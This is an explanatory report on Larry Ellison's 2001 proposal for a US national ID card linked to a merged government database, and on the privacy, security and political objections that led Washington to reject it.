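# Larry Ellison's 2001 national ID database proposal and his later views on AI surveillance

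## What Ellison proposed in September and October 2001

Ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called on television for a US national ID card. Over the next few weeks he argued for linking the card to a central database that would combine the records of many separate agencies so that officials could search them together. He offered to provide Oracle's software for the database free. In September 2024 Ellison said that AI-monitored cameras would keep citizens "on their best behavior", and commentators have revisited the 2001 proposal in light of that remark.

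Ellison and two partners founded Oracle in 1977. By 2002 it was the second-largest software company after Microsoft, according to Sheff's Playboy interview *Larry Ellison* (2002), and for a few weeks in 2000 Ellison had been the richest man in the world. Oracle's main product was the relational database, a program that stores records and lets a user connect those in one file with those in another. Rosen's New York Times Magazine article *Silicon Valley's Spy Game* (2002) gave the example of Ford. With older software, Ford could keep a file of employees and a file of departments but could not easily relate the two. With Oracle's, it could find out which department paid the highest average salary. The CIA was Oracle's first customer, and the company took its name from the code name of a database Ellison built for the agency. In 2001 government business made up 23 percent of Oracle's licensing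 revenue, an Oracle executive told Rosen.

The United States had no national ID card, though more than a hundred countries did, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Identification Cards*. Americans used Social Security numbers and driver's licenses instead. The government had introduced Social Security numbers to track workers' earnings, but their use had spread so far that the Social Security Administration's inspector general called the number "the de facto national identifier" in testimony that Reason (2001) reported in May. Since the Gulf War, the Federal Aviation Administration had required airlines to ask passengers for a government-issued photo ID. But driver's licenses varied from state to state, and almost no ticket-counter staff had been trained to spot fakes, according to Fixmer's (2001) *True Colors* in the trade magazine eWeek.

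### From a card to a "single national file"

Ellison made the proposal on the evening news of KPIX-TV in San Francisco on Friday 21 September. The San Jose Mercury News reported it the next day in *Oracle boss urges national ID cards, offers free software* (2001), and two days later McCullagh copied the newspaper's quotations to his mailing list on politics and technology in *Oracle's Larry Ellison urges national ID card for Americans* (2001). Ellison wanted a card with "our photograph and thumbprint digitized and embedded" in it. A thumbprint used this way is a biometric, a body measurement used to check someone's identity, and a card that stores such data on a chip for a reader to check is a smart card. Ellison also said "We need a database behind that", so that a traveler entering an airport could put the card in a reader and a thumb on the scanner, and the system would confirm the name.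 Oracle was willing to provide the software "absolutely free".

The database Ellison described in those remarks would only help confirm that cardholders are who they say they are, and a register of their names and thumbprints would be enough for that. In the KPIX remarks that the Mercury News printed, he did not say that the database should also hold information about cardholders from the police or the immigration service.

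Ellison set out the larger plan in an article that the Wall Street Journal published on 8 October and its opinion site carried under the title "Smart Cards". He wrote that each intelligence and law-enforcement agency kept its own database of suspects, as did various state and local bodies, and that the country had too many databases. In a passage that Rosen later quoted, he wrote that "the single thing we could do to make life tougher for terrorists" was to ensure that the information in all these databases was "integrated into a single national file".

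Ellison also made the argument in a speech to Oracle employees, which the company posted on its website. The Los Angeles Times' *National ID Card System Failing to Attract Supporters* (24 October 2001) quoted him as saying that Americans had been so busy protecting themselves against their government that "we have made it impossible for our government to protect us". That same week, privacy campaigners played a clip of the speech at the National Press Club in Washington, as Wired News reported in *The Oracle of National ID Cards* (2001). One of the groups at that event, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, later put a recording of Ellison online with its *National ID at the Crossroads*. In it he rejects the idea that the government should create more databases to track people: "Just the opposite is true. We have too many databases." The recording has no date or occasion attached, but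 it may well come from the same speech, and its wording is very close to the Journal article.

When Ellison complained of "too many databases", he meant that the government's information was scattered across hundreds of places, not that the government held too much of it. He wanted it to follow the example of business. Early in 2002 he told Rosen that credit companies already ran a large central database showing where people worked, what they earned and whether they had paid the mortgage late, while an official who wanted to know if someone was a security risk had to search hundreds of databases. Oracle had merged 130 separate customer databases into one, which Ellison said saved a billion dollars a year. Government agencies could not simply do the same, because a 1974 law restricted the sharing of personal data between them. When Rosen asked whether such restrictions needed relaxing, Ellison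 replied, "Oh, absolutely."

### Whether a single file would have caught the hijackers

Ellison cited the attacks as evidence. USS Clueless' *Stardate 20011010.1744* (2001), a blog post written two days after the Journal article, summarized him as claiming that the attack succeeded partly because the authorities could not find their data on the hijackers in time. He told Rosen, "We knew Mohamed Atta was wanted," but said nobody had checked the right database when Atta, one of the hijackers, entered the country. The warrant was from Broward County, Florida, a local record of the kind a federal officer at the border would not have seen.

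Tova Andrea Wang's 2002 brief for The Century Foundation, *The Debate Over a National Identification Card*, gathered the facts then known about the nineteen hijackers. Two were on a government watch list, two had overstayed their visas, and another had broken the terms of a student visa by not attending classes. Different government offices therefore held warning signs, but the men still moved about the country freely.

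Ellison went further in the September 2002 Playboy interview, saying that if the states and the FBI had linked their records, the authorities would probably have caught "half of the terrorists" as they boarded. Wang's figures support only five of the nineteen, or six if Atta was not already one of the five. A match in the records would also have had to be grounds for keeping someone off a domestic flight. A place on a watch list might have been enough, but a record of missed classes probably would not have been, at least before September 2001. It is much easier to defend the claim that pooled records would have given officials a better chance of catching some of the men.

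### The airport check, step by step

Ellison repeatedly used the airport as his example, and he described it in two slightly different ways. On KPIX, the traveler had the new card. In the Journal article, the traveler would show a photo ID, put a thumb on a fingerprint scanner and tell the guard a Social Security number, and the guard's system would check all this against the database. *A National I.D. Card?* (Glassman, 2001) quoted the Journal passage at length.

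1. The traveler claims an identity, by putting the card in a reader or by giving a name and number.
2. The traveler puts a thumb on the scanner.
3. The system compares the fresh print with the one on record for that identity. If they match, the person at the gate is the person who enrolled under that name.
4. The system looks up the confirmed identity in the merged file, where a watch-list entry, an arrest warrant or an expired visa would appear.

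The "single national file" adds the fourth step. In the passage on airports, Ellison wrote only of cross-checking and detecting "false identities", but he left little doubt about the purpose when he told Playboy that the airlines had no way of knowing they had sold tickets to terrorists.

The first three steps confirm who someone is, and they can work without a central database. If the chip holds the thumbprint, the reader can compare it with the person's thumb on the spot. Fixmer reported that a two-dimensional bar code could hold about 2 kilobytes, enough for an encrypted thumbprint, and that most smart cards then in use held between 4 and 16 kilobytes. (The magnetic stripe on an ordinary credit card held about 275 bytes.) Donna Farmer, who ran the smart-card industry's trade association, therefore wondered whether a national ID would need Ellison's software. Her industry had a commercial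 interest in cards, as Ellison had in databases, but John Moore of the General Services Administration, the federal agency then overseeing a project to issue digital IDs to the military, largely agreed with her. He said that the data needed for identification could be stored on the card, and that it should be for security reasons.

Moore then added, "But identification isn't the same as authorization." A card can establish that its holder is John Smith, but not that a court issued a warrant for him yesterday. To decide whether he may board, the guard needs up-to-date records, which have to come from outside the card.

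The hijackers were mostly an authorization problem. According to Wang's brief, they entered on visas from US consulates, and many of them got driver's licenses. Two days before the attacks, a Maryland state trooper stopped one of the group's leaders for speeding, found that his license and his rental car's registration were valid, wrote a ticket and let him go. A thumbprint reader in the patrol car would have confirmed that the license belonged to the driver. The trooper could have learned more only by searching other agencies' records, and only if one of those agencies had information about him.

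Even that search does not strictly need one merged file. Moore spoke of multiple databases linked to the ID network, and a query sent to twenty agencies would serve the airport guard just as well, if it were fast and the agencies' records used the same identifiers. Ellison himself was inconsistent about this. He asked for a "single national file" in the Journal and a "single merged database" in Playboy. He told Playboy that the FBI would probably be the best place to keep it, and in the next sentence he spoke of a "linked database".

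A central database of thumbprints can catch someone who applies for two cards under two names, which prints stored only on the cards cannot do. Each card would match the applicant's thumb, so the issuing office has to compare his print with everyone else's when he applies. Ellison presumably had this in mind when he wrote that a national database combined with biometrics "could detect false identities". It also fits what he told Rosen, that each cardholder should give a thumbprint or an iris scan for the central database to hold. Rosen asked why the government could not keep the print on the card instead, to limit the loss of privacy. Ellison dismissed the suggestion without mentioning the two-card case or any other technical reason. He said only that no one had given him "a substantive example of what will happen that's bad".

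### Was the card to be compulsory?

Early reports differed on whether the card would be compulsory, and Ellison's quoted remarks on KPIX do not settle the question. He said "we need a national ID card" and described a traveler using one, but did not say that everyone must have it. The word "compulsory" came from the headline of The Register's *Make ID cards compulsory, urges Oracle boss*, published on 24 September, and does not match any of the remarks quoted in the article. An InfoWorld report, which survives in summary as LinuxSecurity's *Larry Ellison Advocates National ID System For U.S. Citizens*, had him calling for a card for each citizen, which concerns who would get a card, not who would have to carry it. In December, Fixmer took him to mean that nobody, "citizen and guest alike", should board a plane without the card, which is a natural interpretation of the interview, but Fixmer's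 own.

By 8 October Ellison was denying that he wanted a new card. He wrote in the Journal that the country did not need "one national I.D. card" and that the government could instead phase in digital cards to replace Social Security cards and driver's licenses. These would all be built to a uniform standard such as credit card technology, which was harder to counterfeit. Glassman, a columnist who liked the idea but disliked Ellison, remarked that this still sounded like a national ID card. He was mostly right, because replacing the two documents that nearly every American adult carries with digital ones built to a single standard would give most people a national card under an older name. Ellison was stricter about airports in the same article, writing that getting in "would require" people to give a thumbprint and a Social Security number, whatever card they carried.

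Glassman reported on 30 October that Ellison now wanted voluntary cards, with more rigorous searches for people without one. Glassman called this "a little disingenuous", since anyone who wanted to avoid being hassled would have to get a card. In 2002 both Wang and Rosen described the plan as optional for citizens and mandatory for foreigners, but neither quoted Ellison on the requirement for foreigners.

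Ellison made his plainest statement on compulsion a year after the attacks, when he told Playboy, "I'm not for mandatory IDs." He said IDs "should not be required for most people", though someone who chose to drive would need one. He also said he had only called for a national standard for existing documents such as driver's licenses, pilot's licenses and voter registration cards, but he had proposed more than that to KPIX. It is unclear whether he ever changed his mind about compulsion, because in the September quotations he asks for a national card without saying whether it should be mandatory. He may have retreated under criticism or assumed from the start that most people would not be required to have one.

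### What the free offer covered

Ellison repeated the offer in the Journal article, saying the software would come "with no strings attached". Fixmer reported that Ellison made the offer to avoid any appearance of profiteering from the war on terrorism.

Ellison's gift covered only the database software. According to Wang, it did not cover maintenance, upgrades or the other costs of putting the system in place, and Rosen reported that Ellison himself had said Oracle would charge for upgrades and maintenance. The offer could still be called "no strings" in the sense that the government would owe nothing for the first copy. But a database of this kind would have to run for decades, and an agency cannot leave such software unmaintained, so the government would end up paying Oracle. Critics such as FreedomWorks, in *National IDiocy*, concluded that Ellison's motive was commercial.

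Most of the cost of a national ID program lay outside the database software. Moore's agency was spending $1.5 billion to issue 3 million digital IDs to the military, about $500 each. A national program would surely have paid less per person, but it would still have needed cards, readers at every checkpoint and offices to take thumbprints, none of which Ellison was offering. Fixmer found that database software was among the smallest concerns of the officials and technologists who looked into a national card. Moore's first concerns were getting rival vendors to make equipment that worked together and making sure that the information put on a card was true.

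Ellison thought his proposal could be carried out quickly. In mid-October, around the time of a meeting with the attorney general, he told the San Jose Mercury News that Oracle was working out what it would take to get something running in "three months, 90 days", as McCullagh reported in *Oracle's Larry Ellison lobbies hard for National ID card* (2001). By comparison, the military's project, for 3 million people already on the government's payroll, had a deadline of the end of 2003.

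## Privacy, security and self-interest: the objections of 2001

Most Americans already favored a national ID card when Ellison went on television. In Pew Research Center's *American Psyche Reeling from Terror Attacks* (2001), 70 percent favored and 26 percent opposed requiring every citizen to "carry a national identity card at all times" and show it to the police on request. Pew surveyed 868 adults between 14 and 17 September, a few days before the KPIX interview. The question described a stricter card than Ellison's, since he talked about airports and not about police stops. Pew did not ask about a central database, but 55 percent opposed letting the government monitor their credit card purchases, and 70 percent opposed letting it monitor their calls and e-mails.

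Support for the card fell over the following months, to 59 percent when Pew Research Center repeated the question in 2002. Responses also depended heavily on wording. In March 2002 the research firm Gartner polled 1,120 Americans and found 26 percent for national identification cards and 41 percent against, according to Nextgov's *Mixed messages* (2002). Two weeks later, the association of state officials who issue driver's licenses reported that 87 percent favored a nationwide plan for licenses with biometric identifiers. The association was campaigning for better licenses, so its figure should be treated with some caution. Even so, the gap suggests that many people objected more to the term "national ID" than to biometric identifiers.

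According to Fixmer, archconservatives, libertarians and civil libertarians joined forces against the proposal almost at once. They mostly made the same objections.

### Whether it would have stopped the attacks

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published five reasons to oppose a national ID. The first was that it would not have stopped the hijackers, many of whom reportedly had identification and were in the country legally. FreedomWorks, a conservative group, asked how a card for American citizens could have stopped foreigners who had entered lawfully. Representative Janice Schakowsky told a House hearing in November that a national ID system would not have prevented the attacks (Krebs, 2001, *Congress Reopens Debate On National ID Card*).

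The ACLU argued that a fingerprint proves that the bearer obtained the document, but he may have obtained it by fraud. This is a strong objection to the identity check. Four of the hijackers held Virginia state identification cards, according to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, and the hijackers used false affidavits to get their identification. A thumbprint on such a card would have tied it to its holder but would not have exposed the false affidavit.

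The events at the airport are even more awkward for Ellison. History on the Net's *The 9/11 Commission* reproduces the inquiry's account of the five men who hijacked American Airlines Flight 77. A computerized screening program flagged three of them, and a check-in agent picked out the other two, the brothers Nawaf and Salem al Hazmi, partly because one of them had no photo ID. The airline's only response was to hold the men's checked bags until it had confirmed that they were on board. Ellison's rule would have turned away a passenger with no ID, but probably only briefly, since Salem al Hazmi was one of the four with a Virginia card.

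The objection is weaker against the pooled watch lists. The CIA knew about another of the five, Khalid al Mihdhar, when he and Nawaf al Hazmi arrived in California in January 2000. When it learned that they had entered the country, it did not tell the FBI, and Mihdhar was not on any watch list until late August 2001, according to a wiki biography on Fandom. According to *How the September 11th Hijackers Escaped Detection*, a state trooper in Oklahoma stopped Hazmi for speeding in April 2001, ran his license through the computer, found nothing, and let him go with two tickets.

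Ellison could fairly have cited that traffic stop as evidence for a merged file, because one government agency had information that another agency's officer needed. But the file would have helped only if the CIA had put the name in it. Software can join only the records that agencies are willing to share, and an intelligence agency has reasons to keep its information out of a file that every traffic officer can search. Ellison's case is stronger for the last weeks before the attacks, when Mihdhar was already on a list and an airport check against it might have caught him.

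Watch lists also fail against false names. Someone obtained a US visa under an alias for Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, even though he was on a terrorist watch list. The commission found no evidence that he used the visa. A search by name would have missed him however many databases it covered, but a thumbprint search could have found him if some agency already had his print.

The critics had a good argument against the ID card but a less complete one against the database. FreedomWorks recognized this difference and argued that government agencies could improve their coordination without issuing ID cards.

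### Errors, function creep and the "illusion" of privacy

The ACLU's next three reasons concerned the effects on people who were not terrorists. The ACLU argued that a national ID would need a constantly updated database of every person in the country, which would probably contain many errors. A single error could make someone unemployable until the government corrected the file. The United States had roughly 280 million people, so errors in 1% of records would have affected about 2.8 million of them.

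The ACLU also predicted function creep, the use of a data system for purposes other than its original one. It expected police and other agencies to ask for links to the database, followed by employers, landlords, credit agencies and private investigators. Its example was the Social Security number. *The Demeaning of Identity and Personhood in National Identification Systems* (Sobel, 2002) gives a more recent example. A 1996 law created a national directory of newly hired workers to help officials find parents who owed child support. The directory covered everyone hired after 1 October 1997, whether or not they had children, and by 2002 the government was also using it to track the repayment of student loans.

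Scanning the cards everywhere could also create a new way to track people. The ACLU asked whether each check by a police officer or security guard would leave a permanent record of the time and place. If so, the cards would work as "internal passports" that monitored citizens' movements. Robert Ellis Smith, the publisher of Privacy Journal, expected the police to want a central database that logged every swipe, and he thought the government would eventually issue the cards at birth.

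Smith was speaking at the National Press Club in Washington on 22 October, at the event where the organizers played the clip of Ellison's speech. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Privacy Foundation had arranged the event. EPIC's director, Marc Rotenberg, invited Ellison on 17 October in a letter that acknowledged the short notice. The other speakers he listed included Jeffrey Rosen, who later interviewed Ellison for the New York Times Magazine, and Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography who worked at Sun Microsystems. *EPIC dares Larry Ellison to debate; more on national ID cards* (McCullagh, 2001) includes the letter and a note from Rotenberg: "If he doesn't show up, we may distribute 'Larry Cards.'" Ellison ignored the invitation, according to *The Oracle of National ID Cards*, so the organizers put his photograph on the podium and handed out the cards.

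Ellison did answer the privacy objection elsewhere. In remarks to SiliconValley.com that Glassman quoted, he called the privacy at stake "largely an illusion" and added, "All you have to give up is your illusions, not your privacy." His reasoning, given in the Wall Street Journal article, was that companies such as American Express and Visa already kept databases of people's addresses, workplaces, incomes, purchases and travel. Sobel took that list to describe what the national database would hold, though Ellison may have been describing only the companies' files.

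Ellison was right that the data existed, but a government that knows where someone travels can keep him off a plane or arrest him, while a credit card company with the same knowledge can at worst refuse him credit. Ellison complained that records were scattered across many databases, but this also protected people, because much of most citizens' privacy came from the difficulty of searching them all. Glassman supported a national card but thought Ellison had overstated his case. He granted that a card might reduce people's privacy somewhat, though probably no more than driver's licenses and credit cards already did.

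### The abuse of the FBI's crime database

By the time Ellison told Rosen that nobody had given him a substantive example of harm, the Los Angeles Times had already printed several, on 24 October 2001. They came from the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's system for sharing records on suspects and arrests from all 50 states, which about 500,000 officials could use. In 1993, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had found hundreds of cases of misuse. Some operators sold information to private detectives or helped criminals, and a former officer used the data to track down and kill his girlfriend. In 2001, an FBI manager in Las Vegas and nine other people faced charges over a scheme to sell FBI files to criminal suspects.

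Laurie Ekstrand presented the GAO's findings to two House subcommittees in her testimony *National Crime Information Center* (1993). The national system gave access to more than 24 million records and handled about 1.2 million transactions a day. Only 19 state systems required a password or other identifier to enter the national system, although 30 required one to enter the state's own network first. In 17 states the log identified the terminal but not the user. Users at one Texas agency got past the identification field by typing letters such as "XYZ", and users at a Nevada agency did so by pressing the space bar.

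The evidence on how often people abused the system is thin. Twelve state agencies that kept statistics had detected 159 incidents in fiscal 1992, and one agency accounted for 100 of them. Another 17 agencies kept no statistics but knew of 94 incidents. The total of 253 is presumably the newspaper's "hundreds". Officials described 62 examples in some detail, mostly by word of mouth, and the GAO could not verify them. The Arizona murder is among the better-supported cases, because a court convicted and imprisoned the three officers who had given the killer the information.

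The 253 incidents are a tiny number compared with 438 million transactions in 1992, but the true number is surely higher. Most of the state agencies kept no count, and the FBI discovered the most serious case only through an anonymous tip, after someone mailed a federal agency a price list of government information for sale.

Part of the testimony helps Ellison's case. Ekstrand attributed much of the weakness to the system being a network of state systems with different rules, so that poor controls in one state exposed every state's records. When officials in Georgia discovered that an employment firm was getting criminal records through a police agency there, the firm switched to one in South Carolina. A single database with a single set of passwords and logs could have made this harder.

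It would have done much less about insiders with authorized access, whom the GAO considered the greatest threat and who were responsible for all 62 examples. A password shows that the person at the keyboard is a police dispatcher, but not whether she is working on a case or, like one dispatcher the auditors heard about, looking up her fiancé's political opponents. Ellison's database would have held more about each person than the FBI's did, and airport guards would have used it as well as police.

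### Police checks and race

Opponents also told the Los Angeles Times that police would start demanding cards from anyone who looked suspicious, which would lead to racial profiling. Tom Campbell, a former Republican congressman who taught law at Stanford, thought the whole purpose of an ID card was to compel people to show their papers. Diffie suggested half-seriously at the Press Club that if national cards became normal, anyone who demanded to see one should have to show his own.

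In its fifth reason, the ACLU gave some evidence for the fear about race. A 1980s immigration law penalized employers for hiring illegal immigrants and required them to check workers' papers. The ACLU reported that a 1990 GAO study found almost 20 percent of employers had discriminated as a result. The public mood after the attacks also gave cause for concern. In Gallup's *The Impact of the Attacks on America* (2001), a poll from 14 and 15 September, Americans split 49 to 49 on whether Arabs, including US citizens, should have to carry a special ID. They favored more intensive security checks for Arabs before flights by 58 to 41.

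Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor and civil libertarian, thought a card would make profiling less common. In the New York Times of 13 October he proposed an optional card, which he said would trade "a little less anonymity for a lot more security". It would hold a name, address, photograph and fingerprint. Cardholders could pass through airport or building security faster, while others could expect a closer search. Dershowitz argued that a guard who could check a card would have less reason to judge an Arab passenger by his appearance. He added that a card need not change the rules on when police may ask for identification.

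The legal rules might well have stayed the same, but Sobel pointed out that police might ask for ID more often once everyone was likely to have it. Barry Steinhardt of the ACLU said that an optional card casts suspicion on those who decline it, referring to a "trusted traveler" card the government was considering for airline passengers.

Another problem with Dershowitz's plan was that it included Ellison's identity check but not the merged database. The hijackers could have applied for Dershowitz's card, and a guard who trusted it would have let them through. The card would be a good reason not to search someone only if the guard also checked the name against current records, and that would require the database civil libertarians feared most.

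### Oracle's interest and the detectives

On 24 September, the Monday after the KPIX interview, The Register wrote that Ellison was looking after his shareholders by creating a new market while the existing ones were weak, and that Oracle could expect consulting work and further applications to follow. FreedomWorks thought the eventual contract might be worth tens of billions of dollars. The internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton mocked up a card in *Sample of Larry Ellison's new National ID Card* and reminded readers of the fees to come.

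Ellison replied by pointing to the gift and assuring readers of the Journal that the government alone could maintain and run the database. But when Rosen later asked whether the database would be built and run on Oracle's software, Ellison said he thought "it is going to be an Oracle database" and added, "And we're going to track everything." Slashdot's *Silicon Valley vs. Your Privacy* (2002) highlighted the passage.

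Some critics objected to Ellison's own conduct. In June 2000 Oracle admitted hiring a Washington detective agency to investigate two organizations that supported Microsoft during its antitrust trial, the Independent Institute and the National Taxpayers Union. Oracle called them "front groups" that had concealed Microsoft's funding. Ellison also described the investigation as a "civic duty" in a San Jose Mercury News report, which Linux Today carried as *Ellison defends snooping on Microsoft as 'public service'*. According to Glassman, the detectives offered janitors $1,200 for a look at the trash, and Ellison said he had personally approved the operation.

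David Theroux, who ran the Independent Institute, wrote to McCullagh's mailing list the day after Ellison's television interview and asked what else anyone would expect from a firm that the CIA had created. McCullagh posted the message on 24 September. Richard M. Smith of the Privacy Foundation said that Ellison's proposal "crosses the line of good taste".

Glassman felt the same way about Ellison but drew a different conclusion about the card. Tech Central Station, the website he hosted, published his column on 25 October under the headline "A National I.D. Card? Yes; Run By Larry Ellison? No". He asked whether a man who was flippant about spying on his rivals should supply the software for tens of millions of identification cards. But he thought the idea deserved serious consideration. He argued that travelers already had to show a driver's license or passport to board a plane, that a high-tech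 card would do the same job more accurately, and that a country as vulnerable as the United States might face greater dangers without a card than with one. He also called the country "almost unique" in lacking one. McCullagh (2001) corrected him in *James Glassman wants national IDs*, naming Canada, Australia and New Zealand among the other countries without one.

Glassman was right to keep the two questions apart. The detective affair is fair evidence about Ellison's attitude to other people's secrets, but there is no suggestion that Oracle misused its customers' data, and who profited from a database would not affect how well it worked. Oracle's commercial interest matters more in judging Ellison's predictions, because he sold the product and was also the main source for the claims that the project would be quick and that a merged file would catch terrorists.

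### Technical doubts and the National Academies' questions

People in the industry also had doubts. Mark Uncapher of the Information Technology Association of America said that "the card itself is not the issue", in Nextgov's *ID card debate resurfaces* (2001). He thought the hard part was verifying that people were who they said they were. A new card is only as reliable as the birth certificate or affidavit used to obtain it. John Moore, the General Services Administration analyst who worried about rival vendors' equipment and false information on the cards, shared Uncapher's concern about verifying identity.

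Combining existing databases would also carry over their errors. FreedomWorks put the cost of getting a card system running at $2.5 billion or more, and expected moving, reformatting and cleaning the agencies' data to cost far more than that. The ACLU cited a Social Security Administration estimate of at least $4 billion.

Scott McNealy, the chief executive of Sun Microsystems, supported a national ID but wanted a different design. In Sun's version, as Fixmer described it, authentication would run on distributed smart devices using Java, Sun's programming language. A chip carried by the traveler could then verify identity in place of Ellison's central database. This would avoid collecting everyone's thumbprints in one place, where a single thief or corrupt employee could reach them all. But like any card without a central database, it would have had trouble flagging new warrants and catching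 people who enrolled twice. Both Sun's and Oracle's chief executives proposed systems that required their own companies' products.

The most careful examination of the idea was *IDs -- Not That Easy* (2002), a short National Research Council study by a committee of computer scientists and other experts. It neither endorsed nor rejected a nationwide identity system. It listed what anyone proposing one would have to settle: its purpose, who would be in it, what data it would hold, who could search it and for what, whether people could refuse to take part, and which laws would protect them from misuse and error. The committee thought "system" was the least discussed word in the debate, even though a card works only with the databases, offices, laws and people around it.

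Ellison had answered some of these questions, such as what the system was for and whether people could refuse to take part. He had said much less about who could search the file, how someone could correct a mistake in it, or what would happen to an official who abused it. The ACLU and the GAO had the most to say about these last three points.

The committee concluded that supporters of such a system should have to present "a very compelling case". It doubted that any single system could meet the needs of all its likely users. It wanted the public to review the goals before anyone chose a design, because abandoning or rebuilding a system already in use nationwide would be enormously expensive.

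## How the proposal fared in Washington, and what followed

The White House had already rejected the idea when the National Research Council's committee published its questions in 2002. On 27 September 2001, six days after Ellison's television interview, the Washington Times reported that the administration had ruled out a national ID card as a counterterrorism measure. Farber's *national ID card* (2001), a mailing-list post, reproduces the start of the article, in which the deputy press secretary said President Bush was not even considering the idea. Fixmer later gave the White House's words as "not considering it at this time", a softer refusal, and reported that Attorney General John Ashcroft had suggested only days earlier that the government might consider the proposal.

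### Ellison's meetings in October

Ellison kept lobbying. He told the San Jose Mercury News on 17 October that he had met Ashcroft and CIA and FBI officials over the past week, according to Weinberg's *National ID Cards at Center of Civil Liberties Debate* (2001). National Review, in an article that McCullagh copied to his mailing list, dated the Ashcroft meeting to Tuesday 16 October. The Los Angeles Times reported that Ellison also met Dianne Feinstein, the California Democrat who chaired the Senate's terrorism subcommittee, and that he said meetings at the White House would follow. His remark about having something running in 90 days came from the same Mercury News interview, when Oracle was still "putting a proposal together", so the figure was an early estimate from the seller.

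National Review wrote that the Ashcroft meeting raised the prospect that the administration would adopt a card. Ashcroft refused to comment, but on 23 October his department said that it had no position on even a voluntary card and was not planning one. Jimmy Orr, a White House spokesman, said the administration was not considering a mandatory program. Nextgov reported him as saying that the administration would not endorse the idea at all.

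Richard Clarke, the president's adviser on cybersecurity, said on 7 November that he could not name one official who supported the idea as proposed. Abreu's *Cyber-security czar snubs ID plan, defends Govnet* (2001) also reports his concession that the administration had no formal position yet. Clarke saw some use for several voluntary smart cards, each for a particular purpose such as boarding a plane or crossing the border. He was speaking at a dinner held by Microsoft, Oracle's great rival, but his account matches the other officials' statements.

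Ashcroft would have been an unlikely supporter of a merged database anyway. As a senator he had opposed creating more powerful databases, according to Government Executive's *White House ambivalent toward national driver's license system* (2002). After the attacks he pushed for wider police powers, but he also stopped the FBI from checking whether the people it had arrested had bought guns. Jeffrey Toobin of the New Yorker described that decision in an April 2002 public radio broadcast, transcribed in Fresh Air's *Journalist Jeffrey Rosen* (2002). The FBI wanted existing purchase records for a terrorism investigation, but Ashcroft read the gun law as forbidding investigators to use them, so better database software would have made no difference.

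Ellison did little better in Congress. Representative Nancy Johnson of Connecticut said in early October that she was considering a bill for a biometric national card. She later told Weinberg that she still liked the idea but was too busy with other legislation, including prescription drug benefits. A spokesman for the chairman of the House immigration subcommittee, which would probably have handled such a bill, said there was "no push on the Hill" for one. The spokesman added in American Banker's *National Smart IDs* that members discussed the subject only when reporters asked. Chris Hoofnagle of EPIC told Multinational Monitor in November that nobody had introduced anything based on Ellison's ideas, "at least not for citizens". Fixmer wrote that it was unclear whether the government could legally accept the free software.

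### Feinstein's bill for noncitizens

On 19 October, National Review counted Feinstein among the card's recent supporters. Four days later she told the Los Angeles Times that she was preparing a bill to require IDs with fingerprints and other biometric data only from noncitizens entering the country. "I think this is where we should start," she said. On 14 November she chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on the technology, *Biometric Identifiers and the Modern Face of Terror* (2001). By 17 November she had introduced the Visa Entry Reform Act, which would create a "SmartVisa" card, according to McCullagh's *Oracle Keeps Pushing ID Card* (2001). In May 2002 Congress passed a law with a similar name that required biometric identifiers in visas.

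Feinstein's plan left out citizens but kept much of Ellison's design. It included a new database that would let immigration officers check CIA information, state criminal files and other records, much as Ellison's airport guard would have done. All the hijackers were foreigners, so a check on visitors alone would have covered them.

Ellison's meeting with Feinstein and his wish, reported by Weinberg in October, to make cards mandatory for foreigners do not show that the bill came from him. Representative Michael Castle was also promoting a smart-card visa, which he described at a 16 November hearing recorded in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Does America Need a National Identifier?* (2002). Castle added that Congress had told the immigration service six years earlier to record when foreign visitors arrived and left, and that the resulting system was still a pilot project at four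 airports.

### What Oracle told the House

Three former Republican lawmakers opened the November hearing, and all advised against a national ID card. Alan Simpson, who had worked on immigration law in the Senate for years, warned the members that "you're going to all fail" if they used the term "national ID". He had seen this happen in 1986, when the House stripped an immigration bill of its provision for a reliable identity check, and in 1990, when a plan to test biometric driver's licenses failed after opponents in the House invoked Nazi Germany and tattoos.

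Newt Gingrich, the former House Speaker, argued that a mandatory card would not help much because terrorists would buy forgeries. But he argued, as Ellison had, for better access to records. He said two of the hijackers had boarded under their own names 42 days after the government knew they were in the country and dangerous. The interval was actually closer to three weeks, because the government put them on a watch list in late August. Gingrich wanted all fifty states to add a biometric to driver's licenses and link their databases.

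Roy Goodman, a New York state senator, said that a group of former police commissioners had unanimously backed a national ID card system, but he was undecided about making it compulsory.

Tim Hoechst, Oracle's senior vice president of technology, testified for the company. He entered Ellison's article in the record in its original form, explaining that editors had cut some of the arguments. He then contradicted the article's main proposal. He said that bringing the agencies' information together in huge government databases was "not only a poor idea, it's not possible", because agencies would resist moving their records into systems they did not control. He added that the government "ought not to be in the business" of building such databases about people. But Ellison, in a statement that Weinberg quoted on 24 October, wanted the information in all the government's databases "copied into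 a single, comprehensive national security database".

Hoechst preferred to leave most databases where they were. If every agency used the same identifier for each person, the FBI and the immigration service could exchange information and be sure they meant the same person. For some purposes, the government could keep a central index that points to records held elsewhere. Hoechst gave the example of a police officer who stops a speeding driver. The officer cannot query every police force in the country for arrest warrants, but he can query one national index, and the Justice Department already had one.

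Hoechst also wanted to move more slowly than Ellison. He thought the technology for a secure biometric card that anyone could use needed to advance, and he suggested starting with driver's licenses and small groups such as airport workers on the tarmac. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told the subcommittee that building an effective system of this kind in 90 days would be "unprecedented".

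Reporters disagreed about whether the testimony changed Ellison's plan. IT World Canada's *U.S. debates merit of national ID cards* called it a "toned-down version" and reported that Ellison had backed off under criticism. McCullagh thought Oracle was making the same pitch as before. Hoechst had made a real change by giving up the single file, but a common identifier would still let an official assemble much the same information about a person from separate databases. Katie Corrigan of the ACLU had anticipated this, telling the hearing that her organization would oppose an identification system that came in through "the back door" of a registry or an integrated database.

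### The wording of the Homeland Security Act

In July 2002, Bush's homeland security strategy proposed encouraging the states to develop uniform rules for driver's licenses. To many conservatives and civil libertarians, this sounded too much like a national ID card. Dick Armey, the House majority leader, rejected the idea in his bill to create the Department of Homeland Security, according to the Associated Press's *GOP Homeland Security bill prohibits national ID card*. The Washington Examiner's *Let's See Some ID, Please* described Armey's provision as a "flat prohibition" and quoted a White House aide who said Bush did not support a national ID card either.

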